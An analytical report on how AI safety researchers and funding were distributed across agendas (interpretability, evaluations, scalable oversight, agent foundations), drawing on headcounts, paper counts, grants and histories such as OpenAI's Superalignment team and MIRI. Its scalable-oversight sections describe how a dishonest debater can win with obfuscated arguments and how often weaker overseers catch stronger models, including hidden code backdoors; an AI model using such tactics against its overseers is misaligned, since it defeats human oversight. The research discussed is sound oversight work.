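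The ratio k/m is mostly a guess. Headcounts come from surveys, and the returns curve might be anywhere between a square root and a logarithm, but the comparison also depends on how important the two agendas are relative to each other. Someone who thinks SAEs will never help with very capable systems and someone who thinks debate is a dead end will disagree about their relative importance by far more than the factor of four between the two curves. T is also a guess, and an error in it matters much more for agent foundations than for evaluation science.

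## How concentrated the field's effort was

Headcounts are among the better-known inputs to these calculations, but they are rough. Two counts from 2025 cover most of the field. One adds up the staff of AI safety organisations and puts each organisation in a single category. The other, a survey by Arb Research, estimates how many people work on each agenda, whoever employs them.

### Staff by organisation

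The first count found about 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations in September 2025. Its compiler looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites to estimate the staff of each. Adding up the active organisations in the main categories gives

- miscellaneous technical research: 210
- interpretability: 122
- evaluations: 100
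- language model safety: 82
- agent foundations: 8

Another hundred or so people worked in a dozen smaller categories. Interpretability organisations had about a fifth of the total, fifteen times as many people as agent foundations. The count has no separate figure for scalable oversight, which is included in the miscellaneous category. Without that category and language model safety, which is nearly as broad, about 330 people remain, two-thirds of them at interpretability or evaluation organisations.

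Some of these figures are wrong. The compiler counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for evaluations, control and several other subjects. Without Anthropic, the interpretability count falls to 82. The compiler also counted all 30 people at Google DeepMind as miscellaneous, although some of them work on interpretability, which makes the interpretability count too low. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so the total is too high by 10 or 40.

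The people missing from the list are a bigger problem. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, pointed out that many people do safety work in places that don't call it AI safety, and that the list left out several Chinese groups. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. The compiler agreed that the total was really the number of people at safety organisations. If academics favour some agendas more than others, leaving them out distorts each agenda's share as well as the total.

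The booms are easier to see in the table's founding dates than in its totals. Fifteen of the organisations were founded in 2024, the first full year of the SAE boom, and they had 83 FTEs between them. Six of the fifteen are interpretability organisations, with 57 of those FTEs. New staff were similarly concentrated in evaluations in 2023, when METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute all started. Those three have 100 of the 136 FTEs at organisations founded that year. Meanwhile, the table's count for agent foundations fell from 18 people to 8, because it treats MIRI's group of ten as closed in 2024.

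The 57 is not a count of people whom other agendas lost. About half of them work at Goodfire, a for-profit company whose investors probably would not have paid for research on tiling agents. The evaluation organisations also relied on demand from governments and AI companies, which had a use for tests of dangerous capabilities but no obvious use for theorems.

The compiler separately counted 489 FTEs working on policy, governance and advocacy at 45 organisations. The 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, so the technical side had doubled in three years while the non-technical side had grown about fivefold. These figures make it hard to argue that technical booms left governance as a whole short of people. The non-technical total is probably too high, though. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed in the table as having 25 people,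 said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI.

Neither table has a category for technical governance work. Someone who designs ways to verify a training run might work at a policy institute, a technical non-profit or a university, and Arb Research leaves such work out. These counts therefore don't show how many people work on this agenda or whether it grew with the rest of governance.

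### People and outputs by agenda

Arb Research divides the field much more finely. Its largest interpretability entry, reverse engineering, is close to the original idea of mechanistic interpretability. Arb Research uses "sparse coding" for SAEs and their relatives, and "iterative alignment" for RLHF and similar ways of adjusting a model's outputs. Weak-to-strong generalisation, a branch of scalable oversight, uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and specifies what it means for them to be aligned.

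The table compares the main figures. A dash means the count has no figure for that row. Totals for whole areas are sums over several entries and include items that appear more than once.

| Area | Staff by organisation, September 2025 (FTE) | Estimate by agenda, 2025 (FTE) | Outputs, year to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, all entries | 122 | – | 202 |
| Reverse engineering | – | 100–200 | 33 |
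| Sparse coding | – | 50–100 | 44 |
| Evaluations, all entries | 100 | – | 183 |
| Capability evaluations | – | over 100 | 34 |
| Iterative alignment | – | over 500 | 18 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | – | 2–20 | 4 |
| Debate | – | – | 6 |
| Agent foundations, main entry | 8 | – | 10 |
| Tiling agents | – | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | – | 3 | 6 |

The ranges are so wide that sparse coding may have had anywhere from two and a half times (50 against 20) to fifty times (100 against 2) as many people as weak-to-strong generalisation. The size of a small agenda is especially hard to estimate, because one or two part-time people make a large difference. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition of the survey, put Alex Altair's agent foundations group at 1 to 10 FTEs, Altair replied that he would call it 2. The organisation count lists the same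 group, now called Dovetail, at 5.

One person can also count towards several entries. Neel Nanda appears under five interpretability entries, including lie detectors, model diffing (studying what fine-tuning changes inside a model) and the monitoring of concepts. The ranges for all fourteen interpretability entries add up to between 384 and 934 people, compared with 122 in the organisation count. Some of the difference must be academics outside safety organisations, and some must be people counted more than once, but neither source separates the two.

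The counts differ most on iterative alignment. Arb Research's figure for that area alone is nearly as large as the total in the organisation count, which includes only 90 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined. The disagreement is about whether an engineer who trains a commercial model to follow instructions is doing safety research. If such engineers are included, RLHF and related methods were by far the most crowded area; otherwise RLHF barely appears in the count, and the crowded areas were interpretability and evaluations. The narrower definition is probably better for estimating what other agendas lost, because it leaves out product engineers.

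### What the output counts measure

Counts of papers and posts depend on how agendas are grouped, though they look firmer than guesses about staff. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and 4 for weak-to-strong generalisation, a ratio of eleven to one. But it splits scalable oversight into several entries: weak-to-strong generalisation, debate, AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems, and a general entry on using existing models to align further models. Together these have 30 outputs, or about 23 without the seven repeats. One repeat, for example, is a paper on whether debate helps weak-to-strong generalisation, which is listed under both. Some of the 23 are only loosely related to oversight. Sparse coding still had more outputs, but the ratio is closer to two to one.

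The nine theory entries, which cover agent foundations and related areas, have 65 outputs, about a third as many as interpretability, from far fewer people. In one entry, at most ten people working on formal models of how powerful agents would behave produced ten outputs. More than a hundred people work on safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, and they produced six. Companies do much of the safeguards work and build the results into their products, whereas theorists mainly produce papers and posts. The editorial of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns that "activity is not the same as progress". A short blog post and a year-long experiment each count as one output, so these numbers are a poor measure of effort and an even worse measure of value.

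The lists also contain mistakes. Among the 34 outputs for capability evaluations, two appear twice, and one is a Coefficient Giving announcement that grants were available. AE Studio, a company with about 15 people looking for overlooked alignment ideas, complained that its entry gave three of its papers invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The links were correct, and the entry now has the real titles.

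How the reviewers searched also affects which agendas look busy. According to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums where the AI safety community writes. They checked the results by hand and asked 50 researchers to review the draft. Work that uses a different vocabulary is easier to miss, so a statistician who does evaluation science but never mentions AI safety could be left out of the survey.

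Even the evaluation science that the reviewers did find is hard to count, because they listed it with the tests themselves. Their miscellaneous evaluations entry includes a paper on best practices for building rigorous tests of AI agents and another that criticises research on scheming for repeating the errors of early work on ape language.

### Change from 2024 to 2025

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on sparse coding, and a year later the estimate was 50 to 100. The real number may have barely changed or grown tenfold. The estimate for attacking models to expose their failures rose from 10–50 people to more than 100. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from over 1,000 to over 500, but half the engineers are very unlikely to have left, and the reviewers more likely changed their minds about whom to include.

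The outputs allow a slightly better comparison. Sparse coding accounted for between 5% and 6% of the review's links in both 2024 and 2025. Its entry grew from 17 outputs to 44, but the whole review grew from about 300 links to about 800. *Methodology* estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which alone would have taken 300 links to about 360. Most of the review's growth therefore came from the reviewers searching more thoroughly, as they partly say.

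The steady share means that sparse coding never took up most of the field's published work, even when it was the most productive single entry in interpretability. The SAE boom could still have been real. Papers appear months after people start the work, so the 2025 list includes a good deal of research that began in 2024, before enthusiasm fell.

Newcomers seem to have been more concentrated than the people already in the field. Interpretability made up 52% of MATS presentations in winter 2023–24 but a fifth of the staff in the organisation count, though that is one programme in one season. Training programmes have since grown so large that their choices may soon affect how effort is spread across topics more than the existing distribution does. By one unpublished estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice the 1,100 or so people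 in the September 2025 organisation count. If even a quarter of these fellows stay in the field, that count is already badly out of date.

### Money by area

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of spending by agenda. Arb Research says that it doesn't collate public funding figures, and company budgets, which pay for much of the work on RLHF, interpretability and safeguards, are private. The previous edition did list announced funding for 2023 and 2024 where the reviewers could find it. In interpretability and the study of how models learn, they found

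- EleutherAI's interpretability work: $2.64 million
- a project on the causal foundations of interpretability: $737,000
- Timaeus, which studies how structure forms during training: $700,000
- a start-up selling interpretability tools: $425,000
- Simplex, which applies a theory of prediction from physics: $74,000

These add up to about $4.6 million. For the larger areas, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives only guesses, "Millions?" for sparse coding and "Tens of millions?" for evaluations. If the guesses are about right, evaluations received more outside money than sparse coding did, although much of the argument about booms has concerned interpretability. Running tests on the most capable models is expensive, so part of that gap may reflect the cost of computing and engineers rather than a judgement about importance.

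Coefficient Giving offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, across 21 research areas. An even split would give each area just under $2 million, but the call doesn't show how much was awarded or how widely the grants were spread. Most of the funding could still go to popular areas if most applications are in those areas.

An agenda can have several funders and still be small. The learning-theoretic agenda has three people and four listed funders: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research agency ARIA. Each may give little, but the agenda's small size is evidently not due to every funder overlooking it.

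### Which directions researchers favoured

Researchers' stated preferences can help distinguish herding from agreement. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, six chose mechanistic interpretability, although two others spoke against it. Four chose black-box evaluations (tests of a model's outward behaviour), and governance research was the third favourite. Mechanistic interpretability and black-box evaluations match the two largest specific categories in the organisation count.

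Scalable oversight wasn't among the three directions that excited the experts most, but it did better on a different question. When the interviewer asked them to imagine that the field had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how, eight pointed to technical solutions. Four of those eight stressed scalable oversight and five stressed safety tests. The write-up suggests that the difference may arise because some people see interpretability as a speculative bet with a large potential benefit and scalable oversight as a source of small but reliable improvements.

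The experts repeatedly criticized the field for relying too much on theoretical argument, thinking too little independently, and failing in the past to consider policy. Someone who regrets the reliance on theoretical argument is unlikely to think that agent foundations needed more people. The complaint about independent thought is closer to an accusation of herding. However, there was no consensus on any of these criticisms, and the write-up doesn't connect them to particular agendas.

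*Big Picture AI Safety* is weak evidence about the whole field. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, and nobody was available from MIRI, the group most likely to speak up for agent foundations. Several of those interviewed worked on interpretability themselves. Not every topic came up in every conversation, so six votes doesn't mean that eleven people disagreed. The interviews also overlapped with the start of the SAE boom. An expert who praised interpretability in early 2024 might have judged the evidence independently or been swayed by the general enthusiasm, and the answers don't let us tell which.

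### Concentration and neglect

In both counts, the field had a few large areas and many tiny ones. Interpretability and evaluations were the largest specific areas in the organisation count, with about a third of the staff between them, while agent foundations had about 1%. But no single method had a majority. Even the high estimate for sparse coding, 100 people, is about a sixth of the technical staff at safety organisations, and some of those 100 are probably academics whom the organisation count leaves out. RLHF could have had a majority only if one includes the engineers who prepare commercial models for release. It is therefore too strong to say that one fashionable method took over alignment, but theory had very few people on any reading of the numbers.

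A small headcount does not by itself show that an agenda is neglected. Arb Research estimates that 18 agendas have at most ten full-time equivalents (FTEs) each. These include tiling agents, tests for whether models can hide messages in ordinary text, and studies of whether stories about AI in the training data affect how models behave. Critics of herding rarely mention the last two. If headcount alone were enough to infer neglect, all 18 would count as neglected, including agendas that may be small because a few people can answer the question.

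An agenda's size also depends on how its boundaries are drawn. The hidden messages agenda has up to ten people, but they belong to an evaluations area of several hundred, many of whom could take up the question within a month if it became urgent. Tiling agents has few such neighbours. The theory agendas with estimates total between 14 and 73 people, and hardly anyone in a neighbouring experimental agenda could switch to them. Two agendas with the same headcount can therefore differ greatly in how quickly they could grow, which matters more to a funder than headcount.

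This uncertainty carries over into estimates of an extra person's value. Under the logarithmic law, the organisation count makes an extra person in agent foundations worth about 15 times (122 ÷ 8) as much as one in interpretability, if the two are equally important. The survey's ranges for theory as a whole give a ratio anywhere from about 5 (384 ÷ 73) to about 67 (934 ÷ 14). At 5, people who are a fifth as good at theory as at interpretability would contribute equally in either. At 67, almost anyone who could contribute to theory at all should move there, provided the logarithmic law still holds for groups of a dozen people, where it is least likely to.

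## Scalable oversight and agent foundations: what held them back

These ratios assume that one more researcher could simply start work. But an agenda may be short of supervisors, money, computing power, access to the strongest models or good ideas about what to try next, in which case another person adds little. If booms elsewhere held back scalable oversight and agent foundations, they did so by taking something these agendas were short of.

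### What an oversight experiment needs

To test a way of supervising AI systems, experimenters need questions they can answer and their judge can't. They also need advisers who know more than the judge and sometimes argue for the wrong answer. Early language models were too bad at arguing to play the advisers, so people did.

Geoffrey Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run such tests, and described them to 80,000 Hours in 2026. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes found tricks that let the dishonest debater win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would build a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something was wrong, and couldn't answer when the dishonest debater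 asked where.

Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so the argument probably contains a flaw. A judge who checks one step will still find nothing wrong 99% of the time.

Irving says nobody has a good solution, but he and Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed a partial one in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Arb Research lists among the work of 2025. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability of each instead of having to find the flaw. Under certain assumptions about the argument's stability, an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. It is unclear how often real arguments satisfy those assumptions.

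Experiments on reading comprehension also began badly. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University put their result in the title of their paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges who couldn't read the story were right 84% of the time after hearing two people debate, and 74% of the time after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

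The judges in these studies lacked information rather than ability, since any of them could have answered after reading the story. A judge of a much more capable system's work may have all the information and still not understand it. Khan and colleagues also gave judges a way to confirm that a quotation came from the story, and few hard questions allow a similar check. The 2025 debate study by Salman Rahman and colleagues is a little closer to real use because its judges already had opinions about the topics, COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved their accuracy by 4% to 10% over a single adviser.

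*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) asked how the chance of successful supervision falls as the supervised system pulls ahead. The researchers treated oversight as a contest and gave the players Elo ratings, as chess federations do. If the other system is D points better at the contest than the overseer,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

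With D = 400, that is 1/11, or about 9%. A system's rating at a particular contest depends on its general ability, but not one for one. Greater ability doesn't raise the rating of systems that are still too weak to play at all, or of systems that already play as well as the contest allows. Some contests also favour the overseer.

A trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted supervisor of the next, until the chain reaches a much stronger system. If the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer and the contest favours the overseer by 300 points, direct supervision leaves the overseer 100 points behind (D = 100), with a 36% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, the overseer is 100 points ahead (D = −100) at each of two steps, and the chance that both succeed is 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41. With three evenly spaced models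 in between, the chance falls to 0.33 because more steps can go wrong.

The researchers had language models play four games and estimated how well chains of this kind would work with the best number of steps. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of success was

- debate: 51.7%
- Mafia, a party game about spotting a hidden traitor: 13.5%
- finding a backdoor that the other model has hidden in code: 10.0%
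- a simulated war game: 9.4%

The chances of success fall further for stronger systems. Games are only a rough proxy for real supervision, but even the best method failed about half the time.

Irving doubts that researchers can fairly test debate with current models. When two models argue, their accuracy falls within a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. He expects a superintelligent system to have no such trouble, so today's experiments provide little evidence about how it would debate, and more researchers could not have fixed this in 2022 or 2023.

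### Who ran the experiments and where they went

University groups did a good share of this work with commercial models, paid volunteers and modest budgets, so basic experiments were possible outside an AI company. Training a large model with debate is much harder to do from outside. OpenAI notes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

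Staffing was a constraint because a few researchers ran most of the experiments and several of them moved on. Barnes later founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Samuel Bowman, the senior researcher on the New York experiments, now leads a team at Anthropic that Arb Research lists under alignment evaluations. Both could have supervised many debate researchers. But Barnes helped start the boom in evaluations, so herding doesn't describe her choice well.

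The *Scaling Laws* paper suggests how easily people can move from interpretability to oversight. Two of its four researchers, Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, had also published on SAEs. The skills overlap enough that a boom in interpretability could easily have drawn researchers away from oversight, and that they could return when they wanted to. Newcomers can also enter oversight through training programmes. SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs trainees with mentors, offered a spring 2026 project under Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind on combining human and AI judgement to spot harmful conversations.

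### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The largest single commitment to scalable oversight came from OpenAI, which announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* in July 2023. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use a great deal of computing power to have it align stronger systems. Scalable oversight would supply the training signal for tasks that people can't evaluate. The plan also included studying how models generalise, automating interpretability, and deliberately training misaligned models to check whether the team's methods would catch them.

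OpenAI staffed the team from its existing alignment group and other parts of the company, and invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. So the team's growth didn't depend only on taking people from other safety agendas.

Its best-known result came that December in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To imitate people supervising a superhuman system, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. They compared the trained GPT-4 with its weak supervisor and with a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, even where they differed from the supervisor's, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The method worked much less well for training reward models, the part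 of RLHF that most needs better supervision.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the promised 20%.

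The team's members scattered, but many continued related work. Of the twelve people who wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Leike, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner went to Anthropic. By March 2026 Leike was leading its Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired a month before the team closed, started an investment fund. Leo Gao and Bowen Baker stayed at OpenAI, where Baker worked on monitoring reasoning models' chains of thought.

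Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI in 2025, but it listed a team under Leike at Anthropic working on what that company calls scalable alignment, and a team at Google DeepMind working on "amplified oversight". (OpenAI's seven-person "mission alignment" team promoted the company's stated mission, and OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.) Scalable oversight therefore lost a promised budget and some momentum, but much less expertise than Superalignment's closure suggests.

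The team lost a competition for chips inside a company that was training and selling chatbots. It didn't lose its people to SAEs, so a boom can't have caused the closure in the way critics usually describe. RLHF had helped create the chatbots, which links the boom to the closure indirectly, but OpenAI's product teams would have wanted the chips whatever alignment researchers had chosen to study.

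Company leaders also differed about how much they needed scalable oversight. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise it when scaled up. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere beyond human level, for which nobody would have any data. He later saw a small version of the problem at DeepMind with a chatbot called Sparrow. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when they taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Someone who shares Amodei's expectation will spend less on scalable oversight, and even if that is a mistake, it may not be the result of herding.

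### What agent foundations had produced

The best-known result in agent foundations is probably *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at MIRI. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner may be unsure whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, even though the answer follows from the definition of pi. The paper describes a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and each share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be provable. The prices serve as probabilities. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

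"Logical Induction" proved that an algorithm can price mathematical claims like a market, so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this one condition. The market learns to charge about ten cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone can compute the digit. It also learns to trust its own later prices. Because this trust is based on probability rather than proof, it avoids part of the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent reasoning about its successors. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and neural networks don't set their beliefs this way.

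Wentworth and others want more results like these, but the same results make sceptics doubt that the agenda will help in time. Eight years after *Logical Induction*, nobody had used it to make an AI system safer.

### Why MIRI ended its programme

MIRI was long the main employer of agent foundations researchers. According to its January 2024 strategy update, the work became its main focus in 2013, and in 2017 it turned to its own engineering-heavy research directions, which lasted until 2020. After several years of reconsidering, it put policy and communications first, as the most promising way to serve its mission. It still intended to fund some alignment research, but had become more pessimistic that such research could succeed unless governments gave it more time.

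MIRI's June 2024 newsletter announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally backed the team, but according to the newsletter, rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly doubtful that its work would yield significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a semi-independent project with its own funding, but decided against both. A member of MIRI's communications staff later described MIRI's remaining alignment research as "much less than before".

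The episode fits badly with the idea that newcomers deserted the agenda for fashionable methods. MIRI ended the posts of experienced people who wanted to continue, rather than struggling to fill them. It hadn't run out of money either, since its end-of-year update for 2024 put its reserves at about two years of spending. MIRI had also moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, when RLHF was a niche research topic and SAEs for language models were years away.

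A weaker version of the herding claim is still plausible. If more people had worked on the theory between 2017 and 2024, it might have advanced enough to change Soares and Yudkowsky's minds. They were pessimistic about the rate of progress relative to the time left, and headcount can affect that rate. But progress would have had to be much faster, and the crowding formula suggests that twice as many people would have produced less than twice as much.

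MIRI's leaders think alignment is too hard to solve in time, but people also leave speculative work because they think alignment is easier than people feared. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and FAR AI, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. He thinks current methods will be enough, since researchers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Both he and MIRI's leaders gave reasons, which makes simple imitation less likely but doesn't rule out social influence.

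For the researchers, the immediate problem became finding jobs and funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Discussions about the team's future, then job hunting and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. An agenda with so few experienced people loses a noticeable part of its yearly output when one of them spends months this way.

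### The groups that continued

Several small groups kept working on the theory. Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL, for example, pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. One of the agenda's starting points is that the world is too complicated for any agent's hypotheses to include a true description of it. The agent therefore works with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and plans for the worst case within each set.

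Alex Altair's group Dovetail studies whether something that behaves like an agent must be built like one. A table listing the best reply to every chess position would play perfectly without planning anything, but no computer could store it. Perhaps any system that plays this well and is small enough to build must contain something like a plan. If researchers proved this, they would know what to look for inside trained models, which could make interpretability more useful.

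Paul Christiano, who did as much as almost anyone to start the RLHF boom, has also gone back to theory. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes his main job as leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. He returned to the center after two years running safety work at the US government's AI agency.

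Attendance at the ILIAD conferences suggests that agent foundations lacked jobs more than it lacked interested mathematicians. The first conference drew roughly a hundred people to Berkeley in 2024, many more than the handful of paid posts in the field, and the organisers ran another in 2025. Not all of the participants work on agent foundations, since the meetings also cover learning theory and other mathematics, and attending for a few days is much easier than changing careers.

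Some theorists fear that a field dominated by experimental work will find it increasingly hard to direct people and money to theory. Others point out that theory already had few experienced supervisors. Losing MIRI made this worse, because independent researchers living on short grants are poorly placed to take on students. Both problems could persist even if every newcomer to SAEs stopped working on them.

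### The Alignment Project as a test

The best evidence of what held these agendas back is how many strong researchers applied when more funding became available. If many did, the agendas had lacked money or someone to organise it, and if few did, they had more likely lacked people or ideas.

In July 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, opened the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million. This was a big sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus cloud computing and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. The institute also wrote its list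 of open questions for outsiders. *Our priority research areas* sorted the questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggested that readers go straight to their own field.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In November 2025, Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 of them were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short (Irving, 2025). By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had funded 60 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted.

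The extra £12 million nearly closed the gap that Irving had described, yet about 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were not funded. The 60 grants averaged £450,000 (£27 million ÷ 60), so funding all 101 at that rate would have cost around £45 million. Either the full proposals cost more than Irving had expected, or the reviewers rejected some on closer review. About one application in eight was promising at first reading and one in 13 got a grant, which is a good yield for an open call in a new field.

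The three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the range came from people with established careers:

- LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what developers could gain by making a system deliberately forget things, an option that designers of human institutions don't have.
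- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Current procedures produce strong models, but nobody can predict well which solution the training will settle on.

The first is close to scalable oversight. The others are theoretical work with consequences for alignment, although neither is agent foundations in MIRI's sense.

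Without the money, hardly any of these people would have taken up SAEs. Economists at Yale and MIT would have gone on doing economics. This supports the recruitment part of Wentworth's complaint, because the fund found capable people whom the usual clubs and fellowships weren't reaching. It is much weaker evidence that booms took researchers from these agendas, because funders could have invited these people earlier without taking anyone off interpretability.

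There are reasons to discount the test. Academics apply to any new fund, and some will have relabelled research they were already doing. The figures cover alignment as a whole, so they don't reveal how many good proposals concerned debate or agents. Interest in AI was also far higher in 2025 than when MIRI was hiring. Coefficient Giving, the main American funder, remembers that earlier period differently. It recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that a lack of talent and strategic clarity limited it at first. People may well have been the main constraint in 2015 and money by 2025.

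UK AISI expected to hold a second round in summer 2026. By August it said on its website it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it planned other academic grants. Irving and several members of the team behind the fund had left by then to start their own organisation, which may explain the change. If so, the project depended on a few people who could judge proposals in a subject that most grant-makers don't know well. The first grants date only from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results.

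### Resolution and the shortage of experienced people

Irving co-founded Resolution, which merged the theory group Timaeus with part of UK AISI's alignment team and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving promised it $160 million, which the grant-maker's chief executive called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant took only six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

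Resolution's founders believe that herding has narrowed safety research at companies to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joins a company to try something else will feel pressure to do urgent work on current models. They have an interest in saying so because they are promoting a rival approach, but Irving has worked on alignment at two of those companies and has experienced that pressure himself.

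They also think that theory has suffered because it is split among small groups. A theorist may prove that honest debate is the best strategy for both players, while a specialist in how networks learn could show that training never reaches that strategy. If the two work in separate organisations and share results every six months, and superintelligence is three years away, they will share results only about six times before it arrives. On this account, the shortage was partly a coordination problem, and the boom in interpretability had little to do with it.

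Resolution hired quickly at first and was approaching 30 staff by August, after a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. But many of them came with the merger or from the British government and were already working on alignment theory. The founders admit that a shortage of experienced researchers limits how fast funders can spend money well, and that their own recruiting may worsen the shortage for others. They don't plan to hire anyone who still needs a lot of mentoring. A new mathematics PhD who wants to work on agent foundations will therefore find more money in the field than in 2024, but perhaps no more people with time to teach.

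The terms of the grant reflect the same doubt. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and made the other $52 million depend on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The founders hope AI systems can make up for the shortage by doing much of the mathematics. They argue that theory gives a second check on automated work, because a research direction has to hold up under both proof and experiment, but they aren't confident this will work in time.

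Resolution lists agent foundations under game theory, beside the design of incentives, as only one of the areas that interest it, and the final selection will depend on which research directors join. The founders expect to apply some ideas from agent foundations to existing language models. Richard Ngo thought earlier newcomers had never been offered that use, and it may attract people whom MIRI's version of the agenda did not. If Resolution's next 30 researchers come from physics and mathematics departments, money was probably the main thing missing. If they come mostly from other alignment groups, experienced people are still scarce and the neglected agendas are competing for them.

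## Evaluation science and technical governance: what held them back

Evaluations were one of the two largest specific areas in the field, so booms elsewhere can't have left them short of people in general. The narrower complaint is that many researchers built tests, while few studied whether a test is valid, how to draw out a model's full ability, how large the error in a score is, or how to interpret a score when the model can tell it is being tested. If researchers herded, they mostly did so within evaluations, towards building more tests.

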